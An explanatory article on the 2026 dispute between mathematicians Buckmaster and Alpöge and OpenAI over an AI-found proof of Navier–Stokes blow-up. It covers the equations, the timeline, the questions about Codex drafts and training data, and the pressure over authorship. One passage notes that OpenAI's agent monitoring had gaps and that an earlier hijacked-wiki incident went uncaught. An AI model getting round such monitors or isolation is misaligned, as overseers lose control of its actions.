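# The dispute between Tristan Buckmaster, Levent Alpöge and OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes proof

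## Who was involved, what was proved and in what order

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a viscous fluid, such as water or air, moves. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model it had not released had proved that these equations can break down, meaning that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, it is the second of the seven to be solved.

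About twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published three closely related results. He had obtained them with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. The pair had kept their unpublished drafts in Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool, and in a statement released with the papers, Buckmaster asked whether those drafts had reached OpenAI's model. He also said that OpenAI had pressured him in two calls on 6 September. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

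OpenAI denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Such data has names and account details removed but may still contain the user's ideas.

### The equations

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official description of the prize problem. In compact notation, his equations for an incompressible fluid are:

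∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

div u = 0

The unknowns are u, the velocity of the fluid at every point and every moment, and p, the pressure. The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right.

Acceleration has two parts. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The term (u·∇)u is the rate at which a parcel of fluid changes velocity because it moves to a place where the flow is different. For example, water speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch of river, even if the velocity at each fixed point never changes. This second term, which causes most of the mathematical difficulty, multiplies the velocity by its own variation in space, so doubling the velocity everywhere makes the term four times as large.

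On the right, νΔu is friction within the fluid. The Laplacian, Δ, measures how the velocity at a point differs from the average just around it, so this term slows fluid that is moving faster than its surroundings and smooths the flow. The number ν is the viscosity, which is high for honey and low for water. The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low pressure, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second line, div u = 0, means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

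Setting the viscosity ν to zero removes the friction term and leaves the Euler equations, which describe an ideal fluid. Because nothing in them smooths the motion, they seemed more likely to break down than the Navier–Stokes equations, and mathematicians have long treated them as the step before Navier–Stokes. The Clay Institute never put them on its prize list, though Fefferman called the same questions open and very important for Euler too.

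### Blow-up, with and without a force

A smooth flow is one that can be differentiated any number of times, with no jumps, corners or infinities. A flow that starts smooth stays smooth for at least a short time. Finite-time blow-up means that it stops being smooth at some finite time. In the Navier–Stokes case, the speed must then grow without bound. In the Euler case, the vorticity, or local rate of spin, must grow without bound, but the speed may stay finite. Mathematicians proved long ago that neither kind of blow-up happens in two dimensions.

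No real fluid moves infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but water is made of molecules, so a blow-up is where the equations stop being a good model.

In an unforced problem, f is zero and the fluid has only its starting motion. In a forced problem, the mathematician may also choose f, which would make blowup trivial to produce without a further condition. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that any incompressible flow solves the equations if f is defined as the remainder left by the other terms. One could choose a flow that blows up and call its remainder the force, but that remainder would normally blow up too. A forced result is therefore worth something only if the force stays well-behaved, and the prize problem requires f to be smooth. The individual terms may become infinite, but they must cancel so precisely that the remainder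 stays smooth through the moment of breakdown.

Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

- **A:** with no outside force, every smooth starting flow in infinite space has a smooth solution for all time.
- **B:** the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space, like identical boxes stacked in every direction.
- **C:** in infinite space there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution of bounded energy lasts for all time.
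- **D:** the same kind of breakdown occurs for periodic flows.

Fefferman's statements C and D explicitly allow a smooth outside force, though some press reports wrongly said that the prize version excludes one. Fefferman does restrict the kind of force. In C, for instance, f and all its derivatives must decay faster than any power of distance and time. Under its prize rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) will evaluate a resolution of Navier–Stokes in either direction, so a proof of breakdown counts as much as a proof of smoothness.

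Of the four statements, A and B concern only fluids without a force, so a forced blow-up proves C but does not refute A. Refuting A requires a blow-up with f equal to zero, and many specialists cared more about that unforced question. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but not the main one. OpenAI's result meets the official wording, and whether leaving the unforced question open lowers its value is a matter of taste.

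### The people

Buckmaster works on the mathematics of fluids. He and a colleague, Vicol, had earlier proved that weak, or generalised, solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations need not be unique, a result OpenAI cites in its paper. He describes his work with Alpöge as a personal collaboration, with no agreement between their employers. A third mathematician, Matei Coiculescu, co-wrote one of the September papers.

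The central figure at OpenAI is Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team. He and another OpenAI mathematician, whom Buckmaster does not name, took part in both calls on 6 September. Alpöge was not on the calls but exchanged text messages with OpenAI that day.

The pair started from the work of Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, of CUNEF University. For several years the two had been building forced blow-ups by hand, while most of the field relied on computer-assisted estimates. They assemble a solution from infinitely many layers, each on a finer scale than the one before. By 2023 this method had given them a blow-up for the Euler equations, but with a rough force. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) cites that paper under a title that puts the force in the class C^{1,1/2−ε},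 which means roughly that it has a continuous first derivative and perhaps no second one. The prize problem requires a force with derivatives of every order, and the pair set out to close that gap.

It is less clear how much OpenAI relied on the same programme. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams relied heavily on it, and Fefferman calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story in the same article. But the historical survey in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not mention them.

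### The tools

Lean is software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language by a person or an AI. Humans still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what they intended, but once they have, a proof that passes the check has no gaps. OpenAI put its Lean files in a public repository, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can run the check. The correctness of the main theorems is therefore not part of the dispute.

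Codex is a commercial product that runs on OpenAI's models, and whatever a user types or uploads passes through OpenAI's systems. Buckmaster writes that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into it throughout the project. He says they used GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex and, more recently, GPT-6 Astra, the latter only for write-ups and for auditing their arguments. They also used Anthropic's Claude. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, their paper on porous media, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu explain that Claude picked out the key elements of the older proof and reproduced its argument, and that Claude and Codex then wrote most of the text under their direction.

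OpenAI found its own proof with an unreleased model, not with either of those. It calls this model internal and describes it as significantly more capable than Astra. Thousands of agents running the model worked on the problem at the same time, and they could use tools and message one another.

### Who proved what

Before the September announcements, the two sides were working on overlapping families of equations. The table shows the results each side had when it made its announcement.

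| Equations | Outside force | Who proved blow-up | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porous medium (2D) | Smooth | The pair, with Coiculescu | 7 September |
| Boussinesq (2D, no viscosity) | Smooth | The pair | 7 September |
| Euler (3D) | Smooth | The pair | 7 September |
| Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity | Not stated | The pair; Lean check unfinished | Withheld |
| Euler (3D) | None | OpenAI | 8 September |
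| Navier–Stokes (3D), statements C and D | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |

The porous medium equation describes fluid seeping through something like sand, driven by differences in density. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proved that its solutions can blow up under a force that was smooth in space but not shown to be smooth in time. The new result is the smallest advance of the three. It makes the force smooth in both space and time, up to and including the moment of blow-up, and moves the construction to a periodic setting.

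The Boussinesq equations describe a fluid in which warmer parts rise and cooler parts sink. In *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge and Buckmaster start the fluid from rest. The temperature stays bounded while its gradient, how steeply it changes from place to place, tends to infinity. Their Euler result, the closest to the prize problem, concerns flows in infinite space that swirl around an axis, under a force confined to a fixed region.

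They had an unfinished proof for the hypo-dissipative version of Navier–Stokes, in which a weaker smoothing term replaces ordinary friction, but no proof for Navier–Stokes itself. Buckmaster mentioned the unfinished proof on 7 September but held the paper back because Lean had not finished checking it. He had explained the main ideas by phone to Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who judged in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that the pair's method was highly likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

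OpenAI's theorem covers that last step. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a limited time, that sets a resting fluid in motion and makes its speed grow without bound while its total energy stays finite. This is statement C. The moving fluid never leaves a fixed region, so one can enclose it in a box and repeat the box periodically, which gives statement D.

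Both sides had results on the Euler equations, but Buckmaster and Alpöge's requires a force acting on the fluid and OpenAI's does not. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to prove the forced case, and it has said that it does not intend to claim the Clay prize.

### The order of events

Much of the argument turns on what happened before what, and several of the dates have only one side behind them.

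| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 August | The pair obtain the forced Boussinesq and Euler results | Buckmaster's word |
| 22 August | The pair verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster's word |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training its internal model | OpenAI's word |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours and starts work on the Millennium problems | OpenAI's word for the date |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster, who published the text |
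| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI's word |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and contacts the pair; the two calls follow | Lean date: OpenAI's word. Contact: both sides |
| 7 September, shortly before midnight | The pair's papers and Buckmaster's statement appear | Public record |
| 8 September, morning | OpenAI announces its results | Public record |

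The last two rows are beyond dispute. In a post timestamped 04:27 UTC on 8 September, just after midnight in New York, Tao (2026) describes the pair's results as public and formalised in Lean. OpenAI made its first announcement hours later.

OpenAI's dates come from its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and nobody outside the company can check them, but they are consistent with each other. OpenAI reports that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that the Lean work took another 17. If the agents started at 6 p.m. on Tuesday 1 September, they would have found the proof at 10 a.m. on Saturday, and the Lean check would have ended at 3 a.m. on Sunday. Buckmaster dates OpenAI's request to meet "at any point today" to 12:45 that Sunday. This doesn't prove that the work began on 1 September, but an invented start date would have had to fit the other reported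 times.

The pair's August dates are no easier to verify. Buckmaster and his co-authors meant to print digital fingerprints of the Boussinesq and Euler proof files in the porous-medium paper, so that readers could later match the files to the announcement, but the paper has bracketed placeholders instead. Fingerprints printed in September would not have confirmed the August dates anyway, though the placeholders are consistent with Buckmaster's complaint that the pair had to publish before they were ready.

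OpenAI and Buckmaster agree that OpenAI started after word of Alpöge and Buckmaster's progress had reached it. OpenAI writes that it heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and realised only later that they related to the pair. Buckmaster writes that, during the calls, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt within the past few days, after information about the pair's work had arrived. If OpenAI's date is right, its agents had already been running for two days when Buckmaster sent his email of 3 September, so the email cannot have started the effort.

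According to Buckmaster, the pair's drafts went into Codex throughout the project, so the decisive drafts of mid-August were there before OpenAI began to train the internal model on 28 August. The drafts could therefore have influenced the model through its training data, but the timing does not show that they did.

### After September

On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot produce a blow-up without a force. The question most specialists cared about, whether a blow-up can occur without a force, therefore stayed open for two months.

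On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blow-up for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations by a different route, again with heavy use of AI, and formalised the proof in Lean. Their strategy was to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself on ever smaller scales, then show rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. The same day, they and Coiculescu released a readable proof of blow-up for the unforced Euler equations, the problem OpenAI's agents had solved in September. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) constructs a flow whose speed stays bounded while the vorticity at a single point tends to infinity.

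Outside mathematicians have reworked OpenAI's result for the forced equations by more conventional means. On 27 November, Lei and Ren (2026) published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, a self-contained version that drops several stages of the original construction.

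## The case Buckmaster and Alpöge make

The mathematics has advanced since September, but Buckmaster and Alpöge's complaint still rests mainly on the four pages that Buckmaster published alongside the papers. He begins with the results, crediting the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and says he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He had planned to talk about how much a mathematician and a language model can now do in a month, which he compares to the chess computer Deep Blue's match with Garry Kasparov. He turns to OpenAI only after that, and says he very much wishes he did not have to.

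Buckmaster raises three separate grievances, which readers have tended to run together. He complains that OpenAI began racing him and Alpöge after word of their progress got out. He asks whether OpenAI's model benefited from their drafts. He also describes pressure over authorship in the 6 September calls. He says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name removed because Alpöge works at Anthropic, and that when he warned he would go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career. Any of these grievances could be true without the others, and each depends on different evidence. OpenAI agrees that it started after hearing a rumour. The claim of pressure depends on what was said in two conversations. The question about the drafts depends on training records that only OpenAI can inspect.

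### The race and the email of 3 September

In early September a rumour circulated that Anthropic had resolved a major open problem. Buckmaster heard it on 2 September from a colleague at NYU's Courant Institute, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from someone else. Alpöge had received tips that information about the pair's progress had gone to OpenAI. On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a prominent mathematician at OpenAI, and his statement includes the email with the names removed.

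Buckmaster told the mathematician that he assumed the rumour was about him, and that versions linking Alpöge to a solution were also circulating in the tech world. He stressed that this was a personal collaboration and that he paid for his group's tools out of his research funds, "including footing a large bill to OpenAI". He said the pair would shortly post their paper and formalisation together. They had decided against rushing out a Lean certificate with an unpolished preprint because he wanted people to first read a mathematical argument presented in the normal way.

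Buckmaster did not name the problem, writing only that there was a lot of confusion about which one it was and that he and Alpöge had work "in this area" in which they were confident. He did not mention forcing, or what the pair had been typing into Codex. The recipient learned who was probably behind the rumour but nothing about how to attack Navier–Stokes, so the email does not help explain OpenAI's proof. It is relevant to the race, because OpenAI writes that it "later realized" the rumour related to the pair, while at least one of its mathematicians had a message from Buckmaster suggesting this from 3 September.

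The mathematician replied the same day that details would be useful "to avoid competing here", adding that OpenAI was always thrilled when mathematicians made progress with its models and would be happy to help with computing power. As Buckmaster quotes it, the reply does not mention OpenAI's own effort, which by the company's dates was already under way. The reply can be read as a sincere offer to avoid competing, which would require knowing what Buckmaster was doing, or as a competitor's request for details after the competition had begun. Much depends on whether the mathematician knew about OpenAI's effort, which is unclear from the exchange. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week. On Friday 4 September OpenAI asked to meet that day, but he again said the following week, and by Sunday OpenAI had its proof.

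Four days after the email, the pair did roughly what Buckmaster had said they would avoid. He apologises for the papers at some length. He says the first machine-written proof Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read, and that the two had been working around the clock since 22 August to understand it and make it readable, but would have liked weeks more. He calls the Euler write-up "AI slop" and blames its state on outside pressure.

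This complaint does not depend on any claim about data, and it is the best supported of his grievances. OpenAI says it made the effort partly because of the rumour and partly because of the new model's leap in performance. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing on X, "We were curious if ours could do it too".

### The data argument, link by link

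Buckmaster makes the data argument implicitly, by giving facts in order and leaving the reader to connect them. He says that almost nobody else was trying to reach Navier–Stokes through a smooth force, that OpenAI sent its first prompt after news of the pair's work had reached it, that all the pair's drafts had gone into Codex, and that he got no answer when he asked about training.

Their case depends mostly on the choice of route. The pair had "quietly chosen" it, he writes, and "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it." He does not believe that anyone would find that route in a few days by giving a model the problem statement, which is why the word "forced" struck him as "a bright red flag". If he is right, coincidence is a poor explanation, and the idea must have reached OpenAI somehow.

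But the forced versions, C and D, are in the problem statement, and OpenAI writes that it gave them to some groups of agents and A and B to others to cover every variant. Fefferman's statement doesn't supply a method, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers do, and OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet. If the agents found those papers there, the papers could explain the overlap as well as Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts could. Buckmaster also drew his inference before he had seen the proof, when he knew from the word "forced" which version of the problem OpenAI had settled but not how. Bubeck later gave the inference some support. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a timeline of the public posts and press coverage, he granted at a briefing on 8 September that OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

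The timing shows that OpenAI did not start its effort independently, but it does not establish what OpenAI knew. A rumour alone would have been enough to prompt OpenAI to set its agents to work, and this one was unreliable about the details. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, spent a weekend trying to trace it. He heard that in the original version, Claude had proved Navier–Stokes *true*, presumably meaning that flows always stay smooth, along with the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Anyone who believed that would have set their agents to work on A and B. So either the agents arrived at a forced blow-up on their own, or OpenAI had heard something more specific. Alpöge's tips might point to such a leak, but Buckmaster does not say what was supposed to have leaked. If someone did pass on the method by word of mouth, that would explain the resemblance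 even if Codex played no part.

OpenAI could have seen the work through Codex, because its systems processed any drafts entered there. Processing a draft does not mean training on it, however, and what a provider may do with a session can depend on the type of account. Live Science notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual customer. His remark about paying OpenAI from research funds does not settle this, and his statement does not mention the privacy settings on either man's account.

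Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's side told him that the model did not look up user data. That did not answer the question about training, since a model can learn from a text during training without looking it up later. He asked again, specifically about training, and got no answer. This is significant if the people on the call knew the answer and withheld it, but it means very little if they were mathematicians who did not know what had gone into the training data. Buckmaster's account does not show which was the case.

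Even if every step in this argument were correct, someone would still have to show that the drafts entered the training data and that they made the model better at this problem. Buckmaster had no way to show either.

### What Buckmaster says he does not know

Near the end of the statement, he says that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know what its model had done, or how. "I do not know whether our data was used," he writes, and "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He says he was recording what OpenAI had told him and proposed to him, and when, because otherwise a sequence of announcements would "say something I know to be false". He does not specify the falsehood, but it is most likely the claim that OpenAI had given its model only the problem statement, since he says that claim did not hold up during the calls. He adds that if a model really had closed the gap to Navier–Stokes,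 that was remarkable, and OpenAI should say so loudly and "with the history intact".

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepted that OpenAI had followed a path based partly on rumours of a promising strategy, but he called the insinuation about training unfair despite the disclaimers. He has a point about the effect, because a reader who goes from the red flag to the Codex drafts to the unanswered question will reach a conclusion that Buckmaster declines to state. But Buckmaster had asked OpenAI the question privately twice before publishing it. Bryan also asserted that OpenAI did not train on the pair's input, a claim the company itself was not willing to make that day.

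Many people saw the argument without its disclaimers. By late morning on 8 September, according to eChai, the interpretation that OpenAI had trained on private Codex sessions had taken over X. The post with the most engagement that day, from a user called NIK, had 263,000 views and ended with Buckmaster asking whether OpenAI had trained on his sessions and getting no answer. NIK left out the answer Buckmaster did get, about looking up user data, and wrote that OpenAI had used "his exact approach", which Buckmaster could not have known. On Mastodon, Lemmer-Webber (2026) took Buckmaster to be warning that AI companies "may have snooped" on the research. *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026), on the website Tom's Hardware, had another version of its headline in which Buckmaster said that OpenAI "scraped" his Codex session. Both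 words suggest that somebody went into the sessions to fetch the work, whereas training would not require anyone at OpenAI to have read any of it.

Some press reports also added to Buckmaster's statement. An early Scientific American report said he alleged that OpenAI finished the job "with a single prompt". He actually gives something like that as OpenAI's first version of events, then says that a whole team had been involved and had tried a number of things. Live Science wrote that by 3 September he had heard that OpenAI had adopted the same method, and that he had called for an independent investigation. Neither claim is in the statement. Other accounts were more careful, including Andrew Akbashev's widely shared summary on X, which kept the sentence about accusing no one.

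### What the two men wrote next

Buckmaster's first post after the statement, about six hours later, was conciliatory. He thanked the mathematical community for its support, said the bigger story was "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do", and hoped the labs would "set the petty posturing aside".

He became more critical after reading OpenAI's account of its work, in which the company said it had been training its new model since 28 August, thirteen days after the pair's breakthrough. He wrote that OpenAI was "openly admitting" that it had used training data from after the pair found their result, and asked, "Is it ethical to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer?"

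Given the date, the August drafts could have influenced the model. Buckmaster could have strengthened this point by noting that OpenAI also writes that training was still going on and that it moved its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through the effort. But the sentence he quotes gives only the date when training started, not where the data came from or when OpenAI collected it. A training run that begins on 28 August can use much older text. "Admitting" is therefore too strong, and the question about ethics assumes something Buckmaster had said the night before that he did not know.

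Alpöge, who had said nothing in public until then, was milder. He quoted OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out de-identified data and gave the company "props" for "straight coming clean". The praise implies that OpenAI had something to admit, though it had conceded only a possibility. He added in parentheses that the proof so far looked to him more like another Euler argument the pair had than like their published work.

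Most of Alpöge's post is about the collaboration that did not happen. He wrote that he liked many people at OpenAI and would have been glad to work with them on the last step. He did not care who signed that part and would have accepted every OpenAI employee as an author, though he expected Buckmaster to disagree. He gave up on the idea when he heard of an offer that depended on his removal from the paper. He called this "unstrategic" and thought it unnecessary, because his side of the project had mostly been him and Claude trying things out, not an institutional effort. He was sorry about the outcome because he liked the idea of the labs cooperating on science.

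OpenAI soon dropped the hedge that Alpöge had praised. On 11 September theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training". If that is right, it answers the question Buckmaster had asked on the calls, at least for the weeks that matter most, since the two months began before the breakthrough of 15 August. theHigherGeometer asked why the assurance covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now rule out an influence it had been unable to rule out three days earlier. By Buckmaster's account, the project had been running for most of a year. The spokesperson also mentioned only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

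## The case OpenAI makes

OpenAI answers Buckmaster mainly by describing how it found the proof. If the description is accurate, the company did not need the pair's drafts, because its agents were working on every version of the problem at once and had a copy of the internet to read. OpenAI is the only source for almost all of this. Outsiders can still check whether the account is consistent, and in a few places it is less consistent than the company suggests.

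### How OpenAI says it found the proof

OpenAI writes that on 1 September it set its internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other high-impact ones. Staff divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem, so on Navier–Stokes some worked on A or B and others on C or D.

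OpenAI also gave its agents some problems it considered easier. One was whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without a force. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler proof into their prompts.

At first the staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they had Codex pick out the most useful ideas from each group and used the results to prompt the agents again. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, received this kind of guidance. When a further trained version of the internal model became available during the work, staff switched the agents to it. The agents found the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones had started. GPT-6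 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it and check it in Lean.

In a thread on X, OpenAI (2026) shortened this to a solution "in 88 hours, using around 10,000 coordinating AI agents", which sounds as if 10,000 agents had spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. According to the longer account, the 88 hours began when the first agents started on any of the problems. If the Euler group was among them, only about 38 of those hours remained for the final effort after it finished its proof.

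Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion output tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives, on a call with reporters, put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. This is only a rough guide to what OpenAI spent, because it uses the retail price of a different model.

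### Why the forced route need not have come from the drafts

Buckmaster did not believe that a model given only the problem statement would find the forced route within days. OpenAI says nobody had to choose that route, because it had agents try all of them.

This explanation has become stronger since September. The pair's own proof of unforced blow-up in November means that at least one of A and B is false, so some of OpenAI's groups were trying to prove a false statement. An effort that covered all four statements was always more likely to succeed on C or D, where the agents could also choose a force to suit their construction.

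Sébastien Bubeck wrote on X that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics, according to the news site TNW in *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said this for another reason, but it also helps OpenAI's case. Specialists had mostly neglected the forced versions because they cared more about the unforced question, but people without that background, working from Fefferman's list, had no reason to share the preference.

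The list explains why agents looked for a forced blow-up, but not how they found one. To explain how, OpenAI can point to the Euler proof its agents already had and to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, though it does not say whether the agents used them.

Sam Altman's account of the motive also fits a broad search. He wrote that OpenAI made the attempt because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem, so in his telling the company was competing with a rival's model rather than with two mathematicians. Bubeck added that Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee, unprompted, on the Wednesday of that week, and that Alpöge's posts on X had led OpenAI to think the project was at least partly Anthropic's. Posts by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, collected by eChai, give some outside support for the rumour. Glazer wrote that a friend at OpenAI had told him on the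 Wednesday that the rumour concerned two problems, which matches what OpenAI says it heard the day before.

More than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. A company that knew what was in the drafts would have had little reason to spread its effort so widely. This is probably the best argument in OpenAI's favour, though it depends on figures that only OpenAI can verify. It also concerns only what the staff knew, and a model could have learned from the drafts in training without anyone on the team knowing.

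The order in which the groups started is less clear. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to forcing only after learning of the pair's work. In his statement, he writes that it emerged during the 6 September calls that work had started on the unforced problem. OpenAI writes that it covered every variant but doesn't say when each group received its prompt. Both accounts could be true if the groups on C and D started later than the others, or if the "unforced problem" was Euler.

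The switch to Navier–Stokes raises a similar difficulty. An Euler proof that took 50 hours could not have been finished before Thursday 3 September, the day Buckmaster emailed OpenAI. The recipient learned from the email that the pair were confident in a result, but could not have learned the method from it. OpenAI may have received the email before deciding where to concentrate its agents. Dated prompts would show whether C and D were on the list from the first day.

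### What OpenAI denies, and what it leaves open

OpenAI writes that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before the pair released it, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". Bubeck told a press briefing, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. These denials all concern what people and agents looked at or put into prompts while working on the proof, and none rules out that the model had learned from the drafts in training.

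Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on heightened-security clusters without live web access, according to TNW. This is consistent with the stored copy of the internet, and it would have kept agents from following the rumour online as they worked. The lack of web access matters less for the drafts, which the pair had typed into OpenAI's own product. An agent with access to OpenAI's stored user data could have reached them without the web, and Chen's assurance is the relevant one on that point.

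OpenAI also says that it kept the agents under the monitoring and isolation it applies to all its frontier evaluations. But Brown himself wrote that OpenAI used to run its monitors only on deployed models, not during evaluations, and TNW describes an earlier incident, involving a hijacked German wiki, that no monitoring system caught. Nothing suggests that agents escaped their limits during the Navier–Stokes work, but OpenAI's confidence about this depends on controls that had failed before.

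OpenAI addresses training separately, calling it "unlikely" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but adding that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. In the announcement, the phrase about improving its models links to OpenAI's general policy on user data, so the caveat reads more like a description of normal practice than the result of an inquiry into these two users. Chen similarly wrote on X that OpenAI, like every other company with a large language model, uses feedback and de-identified data from its users to make ChatGPT and Codex better "in a holistic way". "Holistic" suggests general improvement rather than copying particular results, but it is not a technical term and does not limit what a model can learn from a text.

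Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that on the evening of 9 September, a day after the announcement, OpenAI followed its caveat with a categorical assurance to the New York Times about Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts. OpenAI later repeated the assurance to the ABC.

The two statements are compatible. The caveat covers both men and all of OpenAI's products at any time, while the later assurance covers only Buckmaster's use of Codex over two months. Together they leave open whether OpenAI's models learned from Alpöge's sessions, from anything either man typed into ChatGPT, or from Codex drafts older than early July. In the later statement, OpenAI flatly denies that its models learned from the August drafts in Buckmaster's own sessions. If that is true, it removes the most damaging version of the suspicion. OpenAI did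 not say in that statement what it had checked. It might have needed to check only Buckmaster's account settings, if they excluded his sessions from training, but that is a guess.

### How much the staff contributed

Bubeck's first message to Alpöge, which he has confirmed is genuine, said that an internal model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster writes that OpenAI then showed him a prompt and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. By his account, colleagues sent Bubeck corrections to that description over an internal chat during the calls. Buckmaster says that a whole team had worked on the problem and had started the model on easier problems, and that someone had used Codex to write even the prompt he saw.

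OpenAI's announcement two days later supports Buckmaster on most of this. Staff chose the problems, divided up the agents, recognised that the Euler result mattered, moved agents to Navier–Stokes and had Codex pool the groups' ideas. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, telling Metz that the staff had been "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". Quanta Magazine described the agents in one sentence as both autonomous and working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

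Bubeck's phrase "very little human input" is defensible if "input" means mathematical ideas. OpenAI writes that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and a team with no expertise in fluids could hardly have supplied the difficult steps. But choosing which problem to drop and which partial result to pursue is a large part of research and of what a doctoral supervisor does. Most mathematicians who read the phrase would picture a single prompt and a long wait, so it gave Alpöge a poor idea of the project.

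Each new prompt also gave staff a chance to pass on an idea they had heard, perhaps without realising its importance. Bubeck's point about expertise does not rule this out, because a person who knows no fluid dynamics could still suggest, in one sentence, that a group try a smooth force. If the prompts contained only the official statements and the agents' own results, OpenAI could show that by publishing the prompts.

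Bubeck promised in his message to share everything with the pair, including the prompts written by people, and OpenAI says it repeated the offer in later discussions. This counts in the company's favour, since it would have been a strange offer from people who knew that the prompts contained the pair's method. OpenAI publicly released the Lean files and a proof, which is 166 pages long according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026). Neither the files nor the proof records how the agents found the argument.

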